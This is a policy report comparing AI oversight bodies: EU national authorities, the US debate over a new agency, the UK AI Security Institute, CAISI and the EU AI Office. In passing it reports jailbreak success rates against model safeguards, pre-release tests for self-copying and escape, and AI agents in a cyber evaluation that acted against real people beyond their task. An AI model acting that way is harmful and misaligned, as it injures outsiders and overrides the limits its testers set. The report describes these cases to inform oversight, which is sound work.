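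Bank regulators know how banks use software, so it makes sense for them to check AI systems that decide on loans. But every regulator given this kind of role needs someone who understands AI, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that many data protection authorities could not recruit enough technical staff even for their existing work.

### A privacy regulator, a telecoms regulator or a new agency

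Luxembourg, Germany and Spain each chose a different kind of lead authority.

| | Luxembourg | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead authority | DPA | Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms | Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA) |
| Design | Extension | Extension, with a new body inside the agency | Dedicated body, attached to a ministry |
| Legal position | Draft law since December 2024, still pending in June 2026 | Law in force since 29 July 2026 | Agency created in 2023, but part of the national system still in a draft law in June 2026 |
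| Main advantage | Strong independence and experience with personal data | Experience of supervising technical industries | Can hire and organise itself around AI |
| Main risk | Complaints may take up the staff's time | Rights may matter less than innovation | Depends on a ministry that promotes digital technology |

Luxembourg's DPA already has legal protection from political pressure, which Germany and Spain would have to provide in other ways. But it must also handle complaints under the GDPR. If the same staff did both jobs, privacy complaints could crowd out AI inspections, as they have crowded out other investigations.

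The AI Act makes this less likely for complaints about AI itself. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. It therefore has more freedom than a DPA to set aside minor cases and inspect something important.

Spain moved much earlier than the others, creating AESIA in 2023, before the EU had finished the AI Act. Pinto thinks an existing authority can use its experience, while a new one like AESIA may lose time on internal organisation but can build itself around the Act from the start. AESIA is the EU's clearest case of a dedicated AI body, though it is an autonomous agency of the Department of Digital Transformation and shares supervision with sector regulators. The American Atomic Energy Commission showed the danger of putting a regulator under people who want the industry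 it regulates to grow.

Hungary has the same problem as Spain. It made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority, although the Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial. A minister responsible for helping businesses is an odd choice for that role and has far weaker protection from political pressure than a DPA.

Spain started early, but its formal national arrangements were still incomplete in June 2026. All nine countries with complete arrangements had relied on existing bodies or ministers, but ten others that also planned to use existing bodies were no further along than Spain. Parliaments and rival ministries caused most of the delays Pinto describes, and choosing an existing regulator did not avoid either source of delay.

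### One supervisor with two roles

The AI Act itself assigned market surveillance for the EU's own institutions to an existing body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which has overseen those institutions' use of personal data for two decades. The Supervisor's head described the change to members of the European Parliament in March 2026 (Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*).

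The Supervisor set up a separate AI Act unit, with its own head, to keep the work organisationally independent of data protection. It moved some officials from other units and hired others after Parliament helped with the budget. It is also considering new rules of procedure for how the two sides cooperate, including what confidential information they may share.

The separation has some odd results. The Act lets fundamental rights bodies request information from market surveillance authorities. The Supervisor, in its data protection role, is one of three such bodies for the EU institutions, so one part of the office can make a formal request to another. The Supervisor must also assess certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, before EU institutions use them. If one of these systems later causes problems, the Supervisor will have to judge a product it approved.

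The conflict is much milder than at the Atomic Energy Commission, because both of the Supervisor's roles aim to protect people and neither involves promoting an industry. The main danger is that one role will take staff and attention from the other.

So far the AI unit has mostly prepared and advised. It created a network of contacts in the EU institutions and asked them to map the systems that might count as high-risk. Most were in policing, security, justice and employment. Before the bans took effect in 2025, the Supervisor wrote to every institution asking it to stop any prohibited practice and report back. None reported one, but the exercise relied on the institutions' own assessments, so the result is reassuring only if they understood the rules and answered candidly.

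The unit is also running a pilot "sandbox", in which institutions can develop AI systems with the regulator's guidance. Wiewiórowski said one purpose was to find out whether the office had the people and technical skills to run a full sandbox. Few national authorities have tested their capacity so openly.

### The Digital Omnibus buys time

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), which postponed the August 2026 start of the rules for high-risk systems. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. National authorities also have until August 2027 to set up their regulatory sandboxes (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under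 Omnibus VII*).

The extra 16 months for standalone systems give authorities in the countries that were late time to hire and train people before the largest part of the work arrives. But people affected by these systems also wait longer for protection, partly because their governments missed an earlier deadline.

The Omnibus also moves some supervision to Brussels. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among its main changes. The Commission had proposed that the office supervise AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, along with systems that run on a model from the same company. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so under that proposal the Commission would supervise it under the AI Act and the Irish DPA would supervise it under the GDPR. The Garante had blocked ChatGPT in 2023.

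National authorities will still have a large caseload. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk AI must assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to their market surveillance authority. The Commission was still consulting on the form for these assessments in late November 2026. An authority that has only just hired its first AI specialists will have to decide how many assessments to read closely.

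## The argument over an AI agency, 2016 to 2024

Most European governments assigned oversight of AI to existing regulators. In the United States, lawyers, companies and senators debated whether to do the same or create a new federal agency. The debate began in law journals well before ChatGPT's release and reached the Senate in May 2023.

### An agency that certifies, and one that approves

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, compared the institutions that could make rules for AI. Legislators have democratic authority, but few of them know the subject. Courts act after harm has happened, on the facts of one case, and often hear from experts paid by the parties. An agency can hire specialists, investigate on its own initiative and act before harm happens.

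Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. A developer would test its system under the agency's rules and hand over the results and the complete source code. The agency would then run its own tests. Liability law would give companies a reason to apply. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence. If an uncertified system hurt someone, everyone who had developed, sold or operated it would be liable without proof of fault, and the victim could collect the full amount from any of them.

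This could work for ordinary accidents, because a company can estimate what they will cost, but it works badly for harm that a company could never pay for. A firm that caused damage worth a hundred times its assets could pay only a hundredth of it before going bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit is no greater than it would be for damage equal to its assets. Scherer accepted that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, the government might need something like the FDA's drug programme, in which companies cannot sell a product without approval.

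Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, wanted the agency to have that power from the start, at least for the most complex and dangerous systems. A self-driving system, for example, might have to match the per-mile safety record of a typical 2012 car, and the agency could approve it for highways only. For less dangerous systems, the agency could set standards or require companies to disclose how a system works and what errors it tends to make.

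Tutt borrowed his main argument against relying on existing agencies from consumer finance. Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren had argued that bank regulators had the power to protect borrowers but little interest in doing so, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted to protect them but lacked the power. Tutt expected the same problem with algorithms, because many safety agencies would each regulate a small share of them and none would have much reason to become expert.

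Tutt thought the design of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress had created in 2010, was a good model for an algorithm agency. The bureau has since shown a weakness of dedicated bodies, which is that an opponent of oversight can shut down one agency more easily than several. In February 2025 its acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, told the staff to stop nearly all their work.

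### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to a much larger audience on 16 May 2023. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the licence from developers that broke safety standards. Models would have to pass set tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape the developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results. Altman said the models of 2023 did not need such a scheme, but the far more powerful ones he expected would.

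Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, asked for a cabinet-level organisation. He wanted a safety review before a company released a system to 100 million people, and an agency that could recall it.

Several senators liked the idea, and Lindsey Graham compared it to licensing nuclear plants. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had spent most of his career in law enforcement, was more cautious. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but "you guys will run circles around them" if they lacked money and scientific expertise.

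Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also wanted a new agency, but not mainly to issue licences. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, he argued that separate decisions by separate regulators do not amount to a national policy. He noted that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914.

Wheeler's longer article for Brookings, *The three challenges of AI regulation*, warns that licensing protects companies that already have a licence, because new competitors must get one before they can enter the market. Wheeler preferred enforceable codes of conduct. The agency would describe a problem and set a deadline, and a group from industry, civil society and government would draft a code. The agency would then approve the code or edit it line by line, and enforce it. American stockbrokers already work under rules that an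 industry body writes and a federal agency oversees.

### IBM's precision regulation

The third witness at the hearing, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, disagreed with the other two. She asked Congress for "precision regulation", or rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The strictest rules would cover the uses that could do the most harm. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and test high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public.

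When Graham asked whether the country should have an AI agency, Montgomery answered, "I don't think so." But she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised one.

Montgomery made the full argument the following week in The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*. She argued that a new AI agency would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's understanding of railways and the highway safety regulator's understanding of cars, would take years to build, and would add to the existing overlaps between regulators. She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency" by paying for AI experts in each one. A "center of competence" would advise the agencies but not regulate anyone.

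Some academics agreed with her about focusing on uses. TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue* reports on a panel held after the hearing, where the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman said regulators should target harmful outcomes such as discrimination in hiring and housing. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University thought existing law had gaps, since it does not define what makes an AI system fair. She suggested that agencies first work out what they could already handle.

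Both companies asked for rules that suited their business. OpenAI led the market and could easily afford a licence. IBM sells AI to other businesses, and rules on how AI is used would apply partly to those customers.

### Designs in between

In June 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, set out a list of possible designs. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) considers three places for a new AI authority:

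| Location | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| New standalone agency | Builds lasting expertise and can see across sectors | Costs the most to set up, takes longer, and may draw work away from regulators who know their sector |
| New office in an existing body, such as the Commerce Department or the FTC | Starts sooner and can use the host's powers and support staff | The host may bend the work towards its older mission, and other agencies may not see the office as neutral |
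| New unit in the president's office | Sits on neutral ground between agencies | Cannot regulate anyone directly |

The memo also points out that executive departments and independent agencies cannot give each other orders, so any central body would have to rely partly on voluntary cooperation. This limit has weakened since February 2025, when President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review.

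Each authority could find its experts in several ways. Permanent employees would build up knowledge inside the government and have fewer conflicts of interest, but would need competitive salaries. Fellows on loan from companies and universities would know the latest methods, but a fellow might read one company's secrets and then go back to work for its rival. Part-time contractors would cost less but might not have enough hours for a complex review. A federally funded research centre, a private organisation that works mainly for the government, would keep the expertise together for longer but might not save money.

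The memo assumes that AI should be governed sector by sector. In most of its designs, the central authority sets common criteria, receives AI tools for review and forwards them to the right regulator. The memo repeatedly warns that either the authority or the regulator could rubber-stamp the other's work. Frontier models raise a more basic problem. No sector regulator is responsible for them, so the central authority would have to do the whole review itself.

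### Does the harm arise in the model or in its use?

Montgomery's case depends on her claim that AI becomes risky at the point where it affects people. This is largely true in lending. A model that scores loan applicants does no harm until a bank uses it to refuse someone, and a regulator can then compare the bank's decisions across groups of customers. The law against lending discrimination applies whether a person or a program made the decision. In medicine, the FDA already reviews some AI devices before sale, each for a stated purpose.

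Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out to Montgomery that the same general-purpose model can write a joke or a false message about an election, so a list of approved uses is a poor guide to what the model will do. A law can still ban the false message, but this works only if the user has something to lose. A person who wants help making a pathogen will ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment.

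Some AI harms involve no customer. OpenAI was itself running the agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026, so a regulator of banks, hospitals or railways would have had no reason to examine them beforehand. Cases like this support the argument in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) that the law should address AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications.

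However, checks on models can't replace checks on how they are used. A test before release will not show that a hospital has connected a sound model to bad patient records.

### Are experts scarce enough to pool?

Tutt argued that one agency could attract better people than fifty states or ten federal regulators. Scherer was less confident that any regulator would have the expertise it needed. He wrote that when a technology is new, the only people who understand it may be the ones building it, and companies will pay heavily to keep them. The leading methods also change, so specialists in today's AI may struggle to judge the next kind.

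Montgomery's proposal for a centre of competence implies that much of Tutt's argument is right, because a central pool of AI experts would be unnecessary if every agency could easily hire its own. They still disagree about whether the experts in the pool should be able to give orders or only advice.

Whether expert advice to existing regulators is enough depends on the task. To judge a lending model, a reviewer has to know credit law and how banks behave, and can get a statistician's help with the rest. Advice is enough there because the bank regulator already has the power to act. Testing whether a frontier model can escape its developer's control takes people who study such models full time, and no existing regulator needs such people for its ordinary work. If advisers found a serious problem, there would also be no regulator with the power to act on their advice.

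In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a different way to find experts, in which governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Hadfield was then working with OpenAI as well as the University of Toronto, and Clark worked at Anthropic. These regulators could match industry salaries, but they would depend on fees from the companies they regulate, as commercial IRBs do.

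### Does a new agency take too long?

The record on how quickly new regulators can be created is mixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened quickly by taking over an existing staff, while Britain's fertility regulator took years to create. Kelly's *Paths to an AI Agency* found that most of the several American agencies it examined combined existing units, and that small agencies were easier to create than large ones. It was a four-week student project, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the nuclear case.

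Winning political approval for a new agency usually takes longer than recruiting its staff. Two days after Altman testified, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a commission to oversee digital platforms and AI. By the end of 2024, Congress had passed neither that bill nor the national privacy law that Montgomery wanted, so both sides lacked the legislation they needed. Proposals for a new federal regulator returned in 2026.

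Existing agencies can act sooner than a new one where they already have the powers. In 2023 the FTC, the Justice Department and two other agencies announced that they would apply current law to scams and discrimination involving AI, which required no new authority. Existing agencies had no such advantage with frontier models, because they too would have needed a new law to require pre-release tests. Once they have the power to write rules, new and existing agencies must go through the same slow process of analysis and public comment.

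### Is a single-industry agency easier to capture?

Marcus warned the Senate about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Tutt conceded that concentrating authority in one agency increases this risk, but he thought the likely alternative, in which nobody acted, was worse.

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, examined the FDA model in 2024. It saw value in making companies prove that a product is safe before they release it, but warned that approval could become a box-ticking exercise. It was concerned partly because of the FDA's funding, citing an estimate that fees from companies pay for 65 percent of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back on whether it met its deadlines.

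This objection applies to Montgomery's plan too, because many sector regulators also oversee a single industry, as the Federal Railroad Administration does with railways. In Bar-Gill and Warren's account, bank regulators put banks' profits ahead of customers' interests. A new AI agency that oversaw thousands of businesses would not obviously do worse.

An agency for frontier models alone would be more vulnerable to capture. If four developers shared its costs equally, each would supply a quarter of the budget. Its staff would also have few places outside the developers to use their skills. The danger of capture is therefore greatest where the case for a new agency is strongest. Public funding would help with the budget but not with the staff's career prospects.

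The industry's support for an agency was also unreliable. Nine days after the 2023 hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate with executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, they urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Fortune (2025) describes that hearing as all about winning the AI race.

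### Does split jurisdiction leave gaps?

Booker reminded the Senate hearing that several federal agencies regulate cars, including one for emissions and another for safety. Divided responsibility can work when each agency has a clear part of the problem and the power to deal with it. Tutt worried about software used in more than one sector. The same algorithm might drive a car and fly a drone under two sets of rules, and one regulator might never hear what the other had learned from an accident.

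Oversight of lending and medicine has overlaps and some gaps, but a regulator is usually responsible. No regulator was responsible for a frontier model before its release, so better coordination between regulators would not have helped.

A new agency also needs a defined scope. AI Now asks whether it would cover every company that builds AI for its own use, which would include the retailer Walmart. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold based on size, at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. That was just above the largest model then in use, so the order's reporting rule covered no system already in operation. A size threshold keeps an agency small, but someone has to keep revising it.

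In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which made it harder to fill gaps with old laws. AI Now advises Congress to spell out an AI agency's powers. The ruling may cause more trouble for existing regulators than for a new agency, because the "every agency an AI agency" approach depends on applying statutes to things their drafters never imagined.

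### Britain tries the existing regulators

Britain adopted something close to Montgomery's plan as national policy. The government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, rejected a new AI regulator on the grounds that it would add complexity and conflict with the work of existing regulators. It asked those regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force, but ministers expected to later give regulators a duty to take account of them.

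A central team in government would do the work that no single regulator covered. It would monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps and check whether the system was working. Like Montgomery's centre of competence, it could coordinate and advise regulators but not give them orders.

In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools, or about £830,000 each if divided equally among a dozen regulators. It also asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April.

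The plans showed that some regulators were well prepared. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported having about 60 AI experts among its technology staff. The Financial Conduct Authority matched the five principles to rules that financial firms already had to follow, and the medicines regulator was preparing a scheme for testing AI medical devices under supervision. This is good evidence for using existing regulators in finance and medicine, though it comes from the regulators' own accounts.

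None of them had the job of checking frontier models before release. That work went to a new unit, now called the AI Security Institute, which relied on developers' cooperation. The government acknowledged in the same February announcement that highly capable general-purpose models were difficult to fit into a system organised around uses, and said their developers would probably need binding rules eventually.

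In May 2024, the House of Commons committee on science and technology reported that £10 million was clearly insufficient, especially compared with the British revenues of the leading AI developers. It asked for funding that matched the task and wanted the next government to be ready to legislate.

Labour won the election that July and promised legislation for the companies building the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for more money for regulators' AI skills, but also for regulators to report every year on how they had helped innovation. The plan suggested that if regulators held innovation back, ministers should consider giving a central body the power to promote it, with a higher tolerance for risk.

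## Specialist AI units inside existing departments, 2023 to 2026

The United States and the European Union also set up teams like Britain's AI Security Institute to work on frontier models. All three teams sit inside larger organizations that have other priorities.

The British institute is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement standards. The EU's AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's directorate for digital policy.

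| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | DSIT | NIST | DG CONNECT |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and access to models, order corrections and impose fines |
| Staff | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Very small | More than 125 in 2025, across all its tasks |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
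| Pay | Civil service grades, with exceptions of up to £240,000 | Federal pay rules | EU staff grades |
| Access to unreleased models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | No routine testing before release |
| Published output | Evaluations, a report on trends, free testing software | Evaluations, until publication stopped in 2026 | A code of practice and guidelines |

### Testing by invitation

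The AI Security Institute asks developers to provide their models before release. Developers can refuse, but most of the large ones have agreed. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of its host department, DSIT (2026).

In a typical test, the institute's researchers ask the model to do tasks in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and try to get around its safeguards. They tell the developer what they found. The developer can fix the problems before release but doesn't have to.

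One of the first published results was a joint evaluation that the British institute and its American counterpart released in November 2024. Anthropic had let them test an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before the model came out about a month earlier. They reported, among other findings, that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) defeated most of the safeguards they tested, but warned that their time and resources had been limited. Both units were only about a year old, yet they had done technical work that none of the older review bodies could have done and had published a finding unfavorable to the developer.

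*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. That figure comes from the institute's own department, and outsiders can't easily check how serious the flaws were. The institute's other output is easier to verify. It gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. According to *Director AISI*, a job advert the institute published in June 2026, its report on trends in frontier AI found that models had passed expert baselines in biology, chemistry and cyber.

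### Seventeen days without new American models

The weakness of voluntary testing became obvious in September 2026. Early that month Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to the institute. This was a first for the company, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

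Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the developers were American companies and that the government wanted to secure American systems first. The request covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

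The US government then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported the change on 12 October, a day after the Telegraph did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the request becoming public and the reversal. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had already held back Mythos 5.1 by 9 September.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute would need legislation to gain a power to compel. Britain could require a company to submit a model before selling it to British customers, but that requirement would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to a set of American organisations.

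Depending on consent also affects how the institute deals with companies. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which the AI Security Institute published on 12 October, sets out the security and control practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. It argues that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that some of the industry's practices have fallen behind. The institute stresses that it is not trying to impose requirements. The advice could later feed into formal standards, but an institute that needs companies' continued goodwill has a reason to be polite about their failings.

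### An accident in the institute's own tests

The institute had a second problem that autumn, which it had caused itself. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task, in a small number of runs of one of its cyber evaluations. The agents used internet access that the testers had given them so that they would have the tools a real attacker has.

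The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before starting again, it tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring of tests, and reviewed how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. So for about a week in late September, the institute lacked both the newest American models and its most demanding cyber tests.

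Other organisations had similar accidents in 2026, and the institute was open about what went wrong. But a unit that tests dangerous capabilities can cause the harm it is testing for, so it needs its own safety review before it runs a test.

### CAISI's names and directors

The American unit started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It had no basis in statute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that let it test their models.

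In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff that the new centre would be industry's primary point of contact in the government. Lutnick also wanted it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI was therefore asked to act on behalf of the companies it tests. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted the industry it regulated, although CAISI has never had the power to grant or refuse licences.

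It went on testing, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models tested. The result was useful to anyone choosing a model, but it also suited a unit whose job includes promoting American AI, so it mattered that outsiders could read the evaluation and judge it.

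The next year went badly:

- In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him while he was still completing the paperwork. The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).
- By late June there were reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.
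- In July Fall resigned. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in his own post for less than three weeks, became acting head of CAISI as well (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).
- By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The halt to publication caused concern within the president's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about it on 26 June (Budd, 2026). *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) adds that he valued the centre's work on weaknesses in Chinese models. The centre was still not publishing in November.

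Tests that stay secret can still help the officials and developers who see them. But the public can't tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested, and other scientists can't look for mistakes.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with benefits and equipment, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Two former officials, quoted anonymously in the same story, say the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff will soften or bury findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

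Both outcomes are possible, though September's events slightly support the second view, since a White House office had just decided which government would test new models first. But this influence belongs to the White House, and a small unit with a temporary head is poorly placed to insist on a finding the White House dislikes. In 2026, Congress was considering bills that would strengthen the centre or hand its work to a new office.

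### The AI Office gets its powers

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office uses these powers on the Commission's behalf.

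The office first asks a developer for documents. If those don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the model may pose a risk across the EU, the office can demand access and test the model, with outside experts if necessary. It can then require the company to reduce the risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or take it off the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing access, a power the British did not have in September.

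The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of up to 60 experts who are independent of AI developers. According to Pinto, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" when its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel partly makes up for the office's shortage of specialist staff, but its members have other jobs, so they are better placed to spot a problem than to spend three months investigating it.

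The main doubt about the office is whether it will have enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission was hiring when its powers began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

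The office's staff also have to write guidance, coordinate the national authorities and help set up regulatory sandboxes. The rules also keep growing. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

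DG CONNECT also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms, and its record there suggests how long a contested AI case might take. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, in December 2025. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

### Is it better to fine or to ask?

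The AI Office usually sees a model after its public release, because most of a developer's duties under the AI Act begin when it puts the model on the EU market, and the Act does not make the developer wait for approval. The British institute can ask for a model at any stage. It usually sees one before release, and has often received it while there was still time to change it.

The office's access is harder to take away. The US government can't cancel a company's duties under EU law, and a company that wants European customers can't stop answering the office's questions. However, a developer can keep a model off the European market, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, which leaves the office with much less access.

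Companies may also be more candid when oversight depends on their consent. An engineer who tells the institute about a worrying result gets free expert help, but telling the AI Office may mean giving evidence to an investigator. This problem is manageable, since the American nuclear industry and British fertility clinics both report incidents to regulators that can punish them. But the regulator has to show over time that those who report honestly fare better than those who conceal.

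It is too early to compare results, because the institute has worked for three years and the AI Office has had its full powers for four months. So far the office has used the mildest of these powers, such as asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. Data protection authorities got better results from orders than from fines. If the same holds for the AI Office, its power to order corrections will matter more than the 3 percent fine.

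Neither power is much use without people who can find the problem. Britain has assigned more than 100 technical staff to that task without giving them any authority, while the European Union, which has the authority, is still recruiting staff.

### California and New York

Two American states have also placed frontier AI oversight inside existing departments. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, but if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

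The office is good at answering calls at night and sending help to the right place, but judging whether a developer has understood why its model misbehaved takes different skills. The office also cannot punish anyone. The state attorney general brings the cases, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The public does not yet know how well this works. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the office's first annual summary, which will not name the companies, is due from 1 January 2027. An empty summary could mean that developers had nothing to report or that they didn't report what they should have.

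New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, the same time the department already gives financial companies to report a cyberattack. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

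The department is a fairly natural host for the new office because it has examined companies' cybersecurity for years, is used to handling confidential files, and charges the industries it oversees for the cost of oversight. But its examiners don't test AI models, so the office will have to find people who can. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet had to send the office a report.

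The federal government has tried several times to displace laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long-term ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal them, since only Congress or the courts can override a state statute. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would stop states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI.

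Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Developers can then follow the federal rule.

### What the host provides

An existing department gives a new unit a legal basis. Neither the British nor the American institute needed legislation, because a minister or secretary could create a team within a department that already had lawyers, offices and a payroll. Britain announced its taskforce in the spring of 2023 and had an institute by November, whereas the proposal for its fertility regulator took more than six years to become an Act of Parliament.

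A government department can also give the unit's staff access to secret work. The institute's director needs a security clearance and works with the intelligence and security agencies, which have information about hostile states that the testers could not get from a university or company. Biosafety committees lacked this expertise when the government asked them to consider deliberate misuse.

A host department can do the most damage to a specialist unit through pay and hiring. In Britain, the ordinary rules require open competition for every civil service job, which takes time. AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute asked for help. The Commission, which polices fair recruitment, let it hire a small number of people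 without open competition, provided that the roles and interviews met agreed conditions. After checking how the institute used this freedom, the Commission gave it more, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

The exceptions are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing on a 24-month appointment. Someone who starts on those terms in April 2025 must find a permanent post or leave by spring 2027, and may take knowledge of several companies' unreleased models to their next job.

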